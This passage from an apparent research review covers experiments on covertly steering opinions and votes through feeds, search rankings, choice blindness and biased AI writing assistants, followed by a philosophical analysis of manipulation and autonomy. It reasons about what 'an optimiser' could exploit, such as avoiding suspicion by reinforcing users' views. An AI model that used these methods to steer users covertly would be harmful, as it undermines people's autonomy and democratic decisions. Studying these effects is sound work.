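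If this is right, the Meta and X results are compatible. People in the Meta experiments had presumably already followed accounts they had found through the algorithm, so switching it off came too late to undo its influence. The X experiment supports this explanation, because it also found no effect from switching the algorithm off. Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook fit too, because those people no longer saw posts from the accounts they followed. One such experiment in 2018 reduced political polarization. Another, in 2020, appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

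Other explanations are possible. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default, and Gauthier and colleagues could adjust only for differences they had measured, such as age and education. The two companies' algorithms and owners also differ. The best test would be to switch the algorithm on for people who had never used it on Facebook, but few such people remain. Gauthier and colleagues' result is evidence of influence but not of steering, because they did not show that anyone at X intended the shift.

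Experiments like these can also miss changes in public debate as a whole. For example, two groups might stop reading the same newspapers without anyone in either group changing their mind. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated changes of this kind using five years of Italian Twitter data. In the simulation, a chronological feed led users to share posts from a wider range of politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. Warning users about misinformation or prompting them to think about accuracy left the separation between audiences almost unchanged.

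The model reproduced the real ups and downs in engagement well, and those in audience separation moderately well. However, it treated what politicians and news outlets posted as fixed, and they might change their posts to suit a new feed. The model shows what the Meta experiments could have missed, but doesn't establish that they missed it.

### Making feeds less hostile

Researchers have had more success changing affective polarization when they targeted hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. When the extension moved posts hostile to the other party or to democracy further down the feed, people felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving those posts up had roughly the opposite effect. The experiment was too short to show whether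 such changes last.

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

- Two of the alternatives moved compassionate or thoughtful posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down.
- One replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
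- One replaced them with posts that an AI model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- One added news from a range of reliable sources.

On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. American affective polarization has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of growth. The difference between individuals is still very small, as a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person with a normal one about 51 times in 100.

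The two most effective alternatives were adding news, and demoting outrage while promoting constructive posts. Each reduced polarization by a little over 0.04 standard deviations. An earlier experiment, in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets from the other side, reduced it by about 0.03 standard deviations, so effects of this size may be typical.

Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, and three changed significantly. If the alternatives had no effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 40 per cent, but the chance of three or more would be only about 1 per cent. The alternatives therefore very probably had some effect, though the evidence for any single outcome is weaker. The other two changes were in time spent, which fell by about 20 seconds a day on Facebook and rose by about 20 seconds on X, and in users' experiences,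 which they reported as slightly worse overall. The alternatives did not detectably change empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

The effect might be larger if a platform made such a change for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Politicians and journalists might also write less hostile posts if those posts reached more people. Stray and colleagues expect this, but their experiment could not test it.

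### The Russian accounts of 2016

All these researchers had the cooperation of a platform or of the people whose feeds they changed. A foreign government has neither kind of cooperation and must compete with everyone else for attention. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran social media accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. This meets this report's definition of covert steering because the accounts hid who ran them and tried to influence the election.

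Eady and colleagues (2023) compared changes in about 1,500 Americans' survey answers during the campaign with how many of these accounts' Twitter posts each person could have seen. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and it was concentrated among strong Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Trump anyway. Users saw far more posts from American politicians and news organisations than from these accounts.

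This makes a large effect through Twitter unlikely, but it cannot rule out a small one. In a simple comparison of the votes of two groups of 750 people, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.6 percentage points, while Trump won three decisive states by less than 1 point each. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, and the study did not cover the agency's activity on Facebook and Instagram or the separate Russian operation that leaked Democrats' emails.

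### Which outcomes move most easily

The table brings together the main results. A dash means that the researchers detected no change.

| What changed | People and duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Song ranking inverted | 12,207 visitors | Most false popularity became real; the best songs recovered |
| False positive votes on comments | 101,281 comments, five months | Final scores 25% higher |
| Facebook voting message, 2010 | 61 million users, one day | Turnout up 0.39 points |
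| Facebook voting message, 2012 | 15 million matched users, one day | Turnout up 0.24 points |
| Emotional posts hidden | 689,003 users, one week | Word choice changed by 0.02 s.d. or less |
| Facebook and Instagram algorithms off | Thousands of users, three months | — |
| X algorithm on | 1,206 users, seven weeks | Opinions moved 0.12 s.d.; polarization — |
| X algorithm off | 3,759 users, seven weeks | — |
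| Hostile posts on X moved up or down | 1,256 users, ten days | Feelings towards the other party moved about 2 degrees |
| Five alternative feeds | 9,386 users, six months | Polarization down 0.027 s.d. |
| Exposure to Russian accounts (not an experiment) | About 1,500 users, 2016 campaign | — |

These effects are measured in different units, so any ranking is rough, but the popularity of songs and comments moved most easily, sometimes by a quarter or more. Visitors to Music Lab had never heard the songs before, lost nothing by choosing badly and could see what everyone else had chosen. Opinions about current events moved by around a tenth of a standard deviation at most, and turnout by a few tenths of a percentage point. Feelings about the parties moved by a degree or two when researchers targeted hostile posts, and otherwise hardly at all. Researchers detected no change in which party people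 identified with in any of these studies.

An optimiser trying to decide an election would therefore probably achieve more by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents. Persuasion might work better when the candidates are unfamiliar or voters have barely considered the issue, because their choices would then be more like those of Music Lab's visitors.

Most of these experiments lasted weeks or months and changed the feeds of a small fraction of users, who still talked to people with ordinary feeds. None measured what would happen if a platform favoured one side for everyone over several years. The effect could build up as people followed new accounts and influenced their friends, or it could shrink as opponents responded and users grew tired of the content.

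## Do people notice when they are being influenced?

Some Music Lab visitors did not know that the researchers had inverted the song ranking they saw, and they probably felt they were just picking songs they liked. If people generally cannot tell what has influenced them, an optimiser could steer them without making them feel less free, but if they usually can, it would have to hide its influence well or use methods that work even when people notice them.

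### What people can say about their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case for doubting people's explanations of their choices. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

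In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent of responses. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

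Many of those explanations may have been true, because about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without the cue. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by estimating how many students each cue had affected. When they asked students directly about the cues, nobody reported an influence for some words, but for others far more students reported one than had probably been affected. In another experiment, 55 per cent of people who watched a film while a power saw ran outside said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but it had no detectable effect.

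Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, and are right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. They admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.

Critics soon objected to the methods. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (Adair and Spinner, 1981) argued that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have responded to what they thought the researchers wanted. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) revived an older objection to the stocking study. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If each shopper preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the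 one before, she would end up with the last pair, and her reason would be quality. Position would matter only because it determined the order in which she looked, so her choice would not show that position had influenced her unconsciously.

In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review, a philosopher adds that people choosing among identical stockings have no good reason for their choice, so any reason they offer will be wrong. Such errors are weak evidence about choices for which people do have reasons.

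In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, although 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 on average. For choices between films, it was 0.57. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy identified the weights less accurately than the participant did.

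The participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature, which made their reasons easy to report. Even so, the results make it hard to claim that people are generally unaware of why they choose as they do.

This does not protect them from steering. Newell and Shanks distinguish the immediate cause of a choice from earlier causes. Someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, having forgotten that her mother told her so. She knows why she ordered it but not where the belief came from. A voter may say truthfully that she chose a candidate for his record on schools, without knowing that someone arranged for her to read about schools and not about his tax plans. An optimiser who controls what people read can therefore steer them even when they are right about their reasons.

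### Choice blindness and the forced card

People can also defend a choice they did not make without noticing. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they secretly substituted the other one. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared the explanations for real and swapped choices and found very few differences.

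The same thing happens with moral opinions as with taste in faces. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each participant's answers, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Volunteers said how they intended to vote and answered 12 questions on issues that divided the left from the right, such as petrol taxes and unemployment benefits. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. He then asked them to explain some of the answers.

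Participants corrected 22 per cent of the answers they discussed that the experimenter had altered, and nearly all of those who made corrections thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person suspected a trick. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92 per cent accepted a total that put them on the opposite political side. Asked again how they would vote, they had moved an average of 16 points towards that side on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in the group whose answers he had not altered.

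Hall and colleagues concluded that 48 per cent were open to changing sides, whereas polls had put the figure at 10 per cent at most. The 48 per cent includes about 18 per cent who were undecided from the start and another 19 per cent who moved from a clear preference to being undecided. Only 10 per cent switched firmly from one side to the other. The researchers measured the change minutes after the trick and then told participants what they had done, so nobody knows whether the change would have lasted until election day.

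In Argentina, people often failed to notice that their answers had been altered, but the changes had no clear effect on how they planned to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential election. Their 56 participants missed 60 per cent of the altered answers they discussed, but none of those who had named a candidate changed their vote. Some said that their feelings about the other party were too strong, or that the questions had not covered what mattered to them. In an online version that about 3,100 people completed, participants missed 55 per cent of the altered answers. Afterwards, 5 per cent of those whose answers had been altered changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of those whose answers had not, a difference that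 could easily be due to chance.

So people can fail to notice that someone has altered their answers and still not be influenced in any way that matters to the person who altered them. In the Buenos Aires interviews, the chance of noticing an altered answer rose with strength of opinion, from about 14 per cent for the mildest opinions to 40 per cent for the strongest. Argentine voters may have held firm because the race was highly polarised, although the Swedish electorate was also known for its stable divisions. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least momentarily.

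Magicians can use a technique called forcing to influence a choice before it is made, whereas choice blindness concerns what happens afterwards. *Influencing choice without awareness* (2015), by Olson, Amlani and colleagues, describes a magician who flipped through a pack of cards and asked people to choose one they saw. He showed one card slightly longer than the others. People chose that card 98 per cent of the time, and only 9 per cent noticed his influence.

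This is close to perfect covert steering of an individual, and it shows that people can feel they chose freely even when an influence almost completely determined their choice. But nothing depended on which of the 52 cards they named, and the magician had no existing preference to overcome, unlike a campaign trying to win over its opponents.

### Writing with a biased assistant

People who accept an AI writing assistant's suggestions for finishing a sentence may express views they otherwise would not have. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had an assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society,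 compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone, a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote alone, some saw suggestions favouring the tests, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the suggestions were about 24 words long and that writers could accept them by pressing Tab.

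On a five-point scale, the writers who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words moved towards it. The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not fully explain the change.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could see how far each person's views moved. Each participant wrote about one of four subjects. *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026) reports that the AI's suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while the comparison group's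 did not change.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a subject on which few people have entrenched views, so the effect might be limited to weak opinions. The second 2026 experiment is partial evidence against this, since it covered the death penalty, about which many Americans feel strongly. However, it measured opinions soon after the writing task, and neither experiment tested whether the changes lasted or affected anyone's vote. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that changing 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. That is plausible in a close race, but a half-point shift on fracking may not change anyone's choice of candidate.

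Most participants did not think the assistant was biased. About three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the 2023 study, only 10 per cent of those who agreed with the assistant noticed that it was one-sided, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. An optimiser would therefore be least likely to arouse suspicion when it reinforces what people already think. The "reasonable and balanced" question was a poor test of awareness, though, because suggestions can be reasonable without being balanced, and participants could give only one answer for both.

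Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them, and many of them may have been right. In the 2023 study, the favourable assistant raised the share who approved of social media by 10 percentage points, which it could have done without changing most of the other participants' views. The half-point shift in 2026 was larger, but it too is an average. About half the writers might have moved by one point and the rest not at all. The experiments show that opinion shifted across the group, but not which participants were wrong to say they hadn't been influenced.

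In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones help people resist misinformation.

The experiments were not designed to find out why. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They may infer their opinions from what they have written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. Any of these could shift someone's opinion towards the assistant's view even if she knew it was biased.

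People who don't remember their earlier opinion would also find it hard to undo a change. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views, and many changed their minds. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. If AI suggestions have the same effect, a writer who learns of the bias afterwards would see nothing to correct. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside each suggestion as people wrote.

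### Biased search results

A similar method has worked with search engines. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results could change votes. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The American participants read about two candidates in Australia's 2010 election, using a mock search engine that showed everyone the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages favouring one candidate first, another saw those favouring his rival first, and a third saw a mixture.

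In a national online sample of 2,100 Americans, biased search results about an Australian election increased support for the favoured candidate by 37 per cent in relative terms. If 50 voters in 100 preferred the candidate before searching, about 69 would afterwards. The increase was only about 10 per cent in India, where participants were real voters in the middle of a national election and knew far more about it than the Americans knew about Australia's.

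Few people complained of bias. In the online sample, about 9 per cent of those who saw biased results mentioned it, and their views shifted at least as much as the others'. In a small laboratory version, Epstein and Robertson put one page favouring the other candidate near the top of the list, and nobody mentioned bias. The researchers asked whether anything about the results had bothered people, because a direct question might have suggested bias to them. However, this wording could miss people who noticed the slant but weren't bothered by it.

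In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested alerts on the results page. The table's last column applies each increase to a candidate who starts with 50 of every 100 voters.

| Search results | Increase in support | Supporters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, no alert | 39.0% | 70 |
| Biased, with an alert | 22.1% | 61 |
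| Biased, with a more detailed alert | 13.8% | 57 |
| Alternating between candidates | None detected | 50 |

People who saw the alerts spent more time on lower-ranked pages, so the alerts gave them a way to act on the warning. This may be why the alerts helped when warnings about writing assistants did not, although the two sets of experiments differ too much to be sure. Even the detailed alert left about a third of the effect in place.

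*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws and colleagues, 2021) found no effect of search ranking on how much people's opinions changed. The team gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics a balanced set of search results, and varied only how strongly the ranking favoured one side. Participants seemed to move towards whichever view was more common among the pages they read. If so, ranking influences people mainly by affecting which pages they open, and could still matter a great deal on a real search engine, where most people read only the first few results.

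The effect should also be weaker in real elections than in these experiments. The American participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, did one search lasting at most 15 minutes and gave their answers immediately afterwards. Voters have usually had months of news, advertisements and conversations, and many have already decided. The result is good evidence that rankings can influence people who have no other information, but weak evidence for how many votes a search company could change.

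### Does influence need to be secret?

An optimiser would have less need to hide its methods if they worked equally well when people knew about them. Researchers have tested this mostly with defaults, the options that apply unless a person chooses something else. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form, with one approach already selected, about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

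In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) found much the same with real money. Participants in a laboratory could give some of their earnings towards reducing carbon emissions, and a high default amount increased what they gave. Telling them that the default might influence them, or what it was for, or both, made no significant difference.

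One reason may be that a default can work without misleading anyone. People may keep it because changing it is a nuisance or because they take it as a recommendation, and they can be aware of their reason. The forced card, by contrast, would probably fail if the magician announced which card he wanted people to pick. These trials also cannot rule out that disclosure modestly weakens a nudge, because detecting a small difference between two versions of a nudge takes far more participants than detecting the nudge's effect.

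Researchers also dispute how much effect nudges have. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals publish striking results more readily than disappointing ones, so an average of published studies is likely to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, corrected for this bias in the same data and found an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

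The correction depends on a statistical model of which studies go unpublished, and an average near zero can include some nudges that work well and others that do nothing. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the need for a correction in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining the complete records of two American organisations that run nudge trials for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges increased the behaviour they promoted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication, though the published trials also tended to use different kinds of nudge, such as defaults and face-to-face contact.

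Ordinary nudges therefore seem to be weak tools whether or not anyone discloses them, although 1.4 points could decide a close vote. Secrecy may matter more to an optimiser outside the laboratory, where people who discover who is influencing them can complain to a regulator, switch to another service or organise against it. Participants in these trials could do little except change their answers.

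## Is a choice that feels free an autonomous one?

Most of the people who named the magician's card felt they had chosen freely, although he had all but chosen for them. People can therefore be mistaken about whether a choice was autonomous, but saying when they are mistaken requires a theory of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as one who lives by her own reasons and motives, not by ones produced by manipulation or other distorting forces.

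An imaginary case helps to compare the main theories. A town of 10,000 voters holds a referendum on building a bypass. A company from outside the town, which owns land along the route, secretly gains control of the news app that everyone there reads. It moves stories about accidents and traffic jams to the top, and stories about the cost and the lost farmland further down. Every story is true, and anyone who keeps scrolling can read them all. The bypass wins by 5,060 votes to 4,940. If the company had left the order alone, the bypass would have lost by 5,200 to 4,800, so the company changed 260 votes. One of them came from Ruth, who read about a boy hit by a lorry near the school, thought about it for a week and voted yes. She and everyone else in town stand by their votes.

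### Is it enough to endorse the choice?

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that acting freely depends on being moved by the desires one wants to be moved by. In a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982), he compared an unwilling drug addict, who wishes he could resist his desire for the drug, with a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it faded. Frankfurt held that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have stopped himself.

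Ruth easily meets this standard. She wants children to be safe, and she wants that concern to decide her vote. But Frankfurt's view does not excuse the company. In a footnote, he imagines that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and says both people may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who turn on the same light by flicking separate switches at the same moment. Similarly, the vote could be Ruth's own and also the company's doing.

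Watson objects that Frankfurt does not address where people's attitudes to their own desires come from. The citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to love their place in society, might endorse their desires completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation may distort a person's judgement of her desires as much as the desires themselves. Adding a further level of approval raises the same doubt about that level. Ruth's situation is milder, because she cared about children's safety long before the company arrived. But when she checks whether she has good reason to vote yes, she relies on the stories the company showed her.

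Gerald Dworkin also based autonomy on endorsement but did not think endorsement was enough. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) argued that the way a person comes to identify with her motives must also meet "certain procedural constraints". Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his later wording, that no influence may make this process "in some way alien to the individual". Hypnosis would presumably make it alien. Ruth's case is harder because she did the thinking herself, but somebody else chose what she had to think about. Dworkin's wording describes the worry about her case but does not settle whether she was autonomous.

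### Does it matter how the preference formed?

On historical theories, two people with identical beliefs and desires can differ in autonomy because of how they acquired them. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells a story that the philosopher Alfred Mele uses to support this view. Beth is an exceptionally kind woman. One night, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of Chuck, who has trained himself to be wholeheartedly cruel. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him. Beth meets Frankfurt's conditions, yet many people feel that she did not act freely.

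A common explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mind. The company did not do this to Ruth, who read the stories, weighed them and could have changed her mind. Mele has also discussed whether people need a particular kind of history to be responsible for their actions, or only need to lack a bad one. Ruth would probably meet the second requirement, since nothing like Beth's night has happened to her.

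John Christman's historical theory is more demanding. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. In the bypass case, the test is how Ruth would have reacted if she had been told what the company was doing while she was still making up her mind. Her preference was autonomous if she would not have minded, because the accident really happened and she was glad to know about it, but not if she would have scrolled down to look for whatever the company wanted her to miss. Another of the 260 might have reacted differently to the same news, so one of them could have voted autonomously and the other not.

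Christman's test also distinguishes approving of a vote from approving of how one came to cast it. All the voters endorse their votes, but none has had a chance to judge the reordering.

Philosophers also ask whether it matters that a person caused the change. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* considers cases in which something other than an agent causes the same change. De Marco surveys theories that focus on the manipulator, for which such cases are a standard difficulty. In the town, a software fault could have put the stories in the same order, and Ruth would have read the same news and cast the same vote. If autonomy depends only on what happened in her mind, the fault would have been as bad for her autonomy as what the company did. Yet she would probably be much angrier with the company, and with some reason, so part of what is wrong must lie outside her mind.

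### Must manipulation be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert, in the paper's sense, if the target is not aware of it and could not easily find out by trying to understand what was affecting her. The company's reordering fits this definition because it was deliberate, nobody in town could easily have detected it, and it exploited people's habit of reading whatever comes first. It fits even though the stories were true, since lying is only one kind of manipulation. Susser and colleagues think that even a cafeteria that places healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers.

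Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it benefits them, because it leaves them unable to understand their own behaviour. Ruth knows why she voted yes, but not why she had read so much about accidents and so little about the cost. Even if the bypass saves lives, the company has done her some harm, though Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation.

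Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In an example he cites from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father wants to stop his daughter, Janice, from visiting New York, so he tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. Eventually she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She can see exactly what he is doing, but it still looks like manipulation. Klenk also objects that, if secrecy were essential, whether someone had been manipulated would depend on how alert they were. On that view, if one resident had spotted the reordering, the company would have manipulated everybody except her, although it treated them all alike.

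Susser and colleagues can answer the second objection by saying that the company tried to manipulate the alert resident and failed, because in their view the attempt to hide an influence is what matters. Janice's case is harder for them. They suspect that people who use guilt this way are usually trying to hide it and doing so badly, but her father hardly tries to hide it.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person may have to do it. The company fits this definition because it led with accidents to win votes, and would have led with another subject if that had won more. Suppose a safety campaigner had secretly made the same change because she believed the accidents were the best reason for a bypass and wanted people to see that. She would not be manipulating anyone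 on Klenk's definition, but Susser and colleagues might say that she was. Klenk admits that his definition covers a great deal of ordinary selling. He does not regard manipulation as wrong by definition, so calling the company manipulative does not settle how badly it behaved.

The stories might also have reached the top without anyone intending to affect the vote. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) defends a definition of manipulation that does not require intentions. A program manipulates people if it influences them in ways that get around their rational decision-making, and if it behaves as it does partly because it has that effect. If a feed algorithm had put the accidents first because people could not stop reading about them, it might have manipulated people into reading those stories. But it would not have manipulated them into voting yes, because it would have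 ranked the stories just as highly if they had turned people against the bypass.

Barnhill doubts that such disputes are the best use of philosophers' time. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), she suggests working out what worries people when they call an influence manipulative, and whether they are right to worry.

### Could the company defend it in public?

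One worry is that the company could never have admitted what it was doing. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, proposed a test for this in *Nudge* (2008), borrowing the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Under their test, a government should not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend to its citizens in public.

The company would fail this test. It could hardly announce that it had put the accidents first because it owned land along the route and wanted a yes vote. An editor who led with the accidents because she thought readers needed to know about them could say so on the front page. The test therefore distinguishes between the company and the editor even if they publish the same stories in the same order.

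But Thaler and Sunstein had governments in mind, and a company might reply that businesses lawfully keep many of their plans secret. The test is also hypothetical, so a company willing to defend anything publicly could pass without telling anybody. And it applies to the person doing the influencing, so it does not establish whether Ruth's vote was autonomous. Sunstein, whom Klenk quotes, defines manipulation as influence that does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection. Ruth reflected for a week, so the company might fail the publicity test without having manipulated her in Sunstein's sense.

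### From the voter to the town

Theories about individual voters also have trouble explaining how the company could have little influence over any one person but almost complete control of the result. It changed 260 of the 10,000 votes, and nobody can tell which ones. Suppose the reordering gave each of the 5,200 opponents a one in 20 chance of changing sides. That would be high for a national election, though perhaps not for a vote on a road that few people had thought about. The company needed only 201 of them to switch. If they made up their minds independently, its chance of winning was better than 99.9 per cent.

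This suggests that the main wrong may lie in the distribution of power rather than in what the company did to each voter. Ruth's complaint is fairly modest, because the company's attempt to influence her would probably have failed and her vote did not decide the referendum. The town has a much stronger complaint, because one company chose the outcome of a decision that belonged to everyone. Susser and colleagues make a similar connection between the person and the group. They think democratic institutions are valuable because these institutions record decisions that people have made for themselves.

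The damage could also outlast the vote. If residents learned what had happened, they might suspect at the next referendum that their neighbours' opinions were not really their own, and see little point in arguing with them. This could happen even if the reordering had not changed any votes. Residents would have to solve the problem together, by deciding who should run the app and by what rules, because no individual has a right to a particular order of stories.

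Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why the company's power is a problem even before the company uses it. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, which understands freedom as having no master. On his account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases and she has no control over how he does it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel whenever he liked. The company likewise dominates the town from the day it takes over the app, even if it never moves a story.

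Pettit's remedy is to give people effective ways to check and challenge those who have power over them. Suppose an elected board had chosen the same order of stories, published its reasons and let residents appeal. Ruth would have read the same news and voted the same way, but she would have had some control over the people who decided what she saw.

### What if everything shapes our choices?

A sceptic could reply that something shapes every choice, so the company's influence is not special. News has to come in some order, and the old order may not have been fair either. If the app had previously ranked stories by clicks, it might have put celebrity gossip far above the accidents, so the change may have left voters better informed. Ordinary campaigns select facts too. The yes campaign would have put the boy and the lorry on its leaflets, while the no campaign's leaflets would have featured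 the cost. Few people think that reading a leaflet makes a vote less free.

Cyr defends Frankfurt with a more general version of this argument. Everyone starts life with a character they did not choose, formed partly by evolution, parents and society. If people could act freely only from a character they had chosen, nobody could ever become free. Cyr illustrates this with a Greg Egan story in which doctors repair a man's brain using a network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. The man worries that his new tastes are not his own, but eventually decides that everyone has to make a life out of what they inherit. Cyr's argument implies that even Beth could act freely, which many people will find hard to accept.

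The sceptic is right that an autonomous choice cannot require freedom from all outside influence, and probably right about Ruth. She had true information, time to think and the ability to look for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal of complete freedom from manipulation, which perhaps nobody reaches. The company left Ruth further from that ideal, but she could still think for herself and take responsibility for her vote.

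A leaflet still differs from the company's reordering, because Ruth knows who printed it and what they want, so she can be sceptical about it. Susser and colleagues argue that people do not feel manipulated all the time because they can usually recognise influences and allow for them. The no campaign can also read the leaflet and print a reply, but it cannot reply to a reordering it does not know about. And when both sides hand out leaflets, neither controls what the whole town reads.

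These are differences of degree, and a rich campaign that bought every billboard in town would come close to the company's position. Disclosure would not remove all of them. If the company announced on its front page that it was favouring the bypass, Ruth could be sceptical of what she read. But if the app were still the town's only source of news, she would have nowhere else to look, and the no campaign would have to ask the company to publish its reply.

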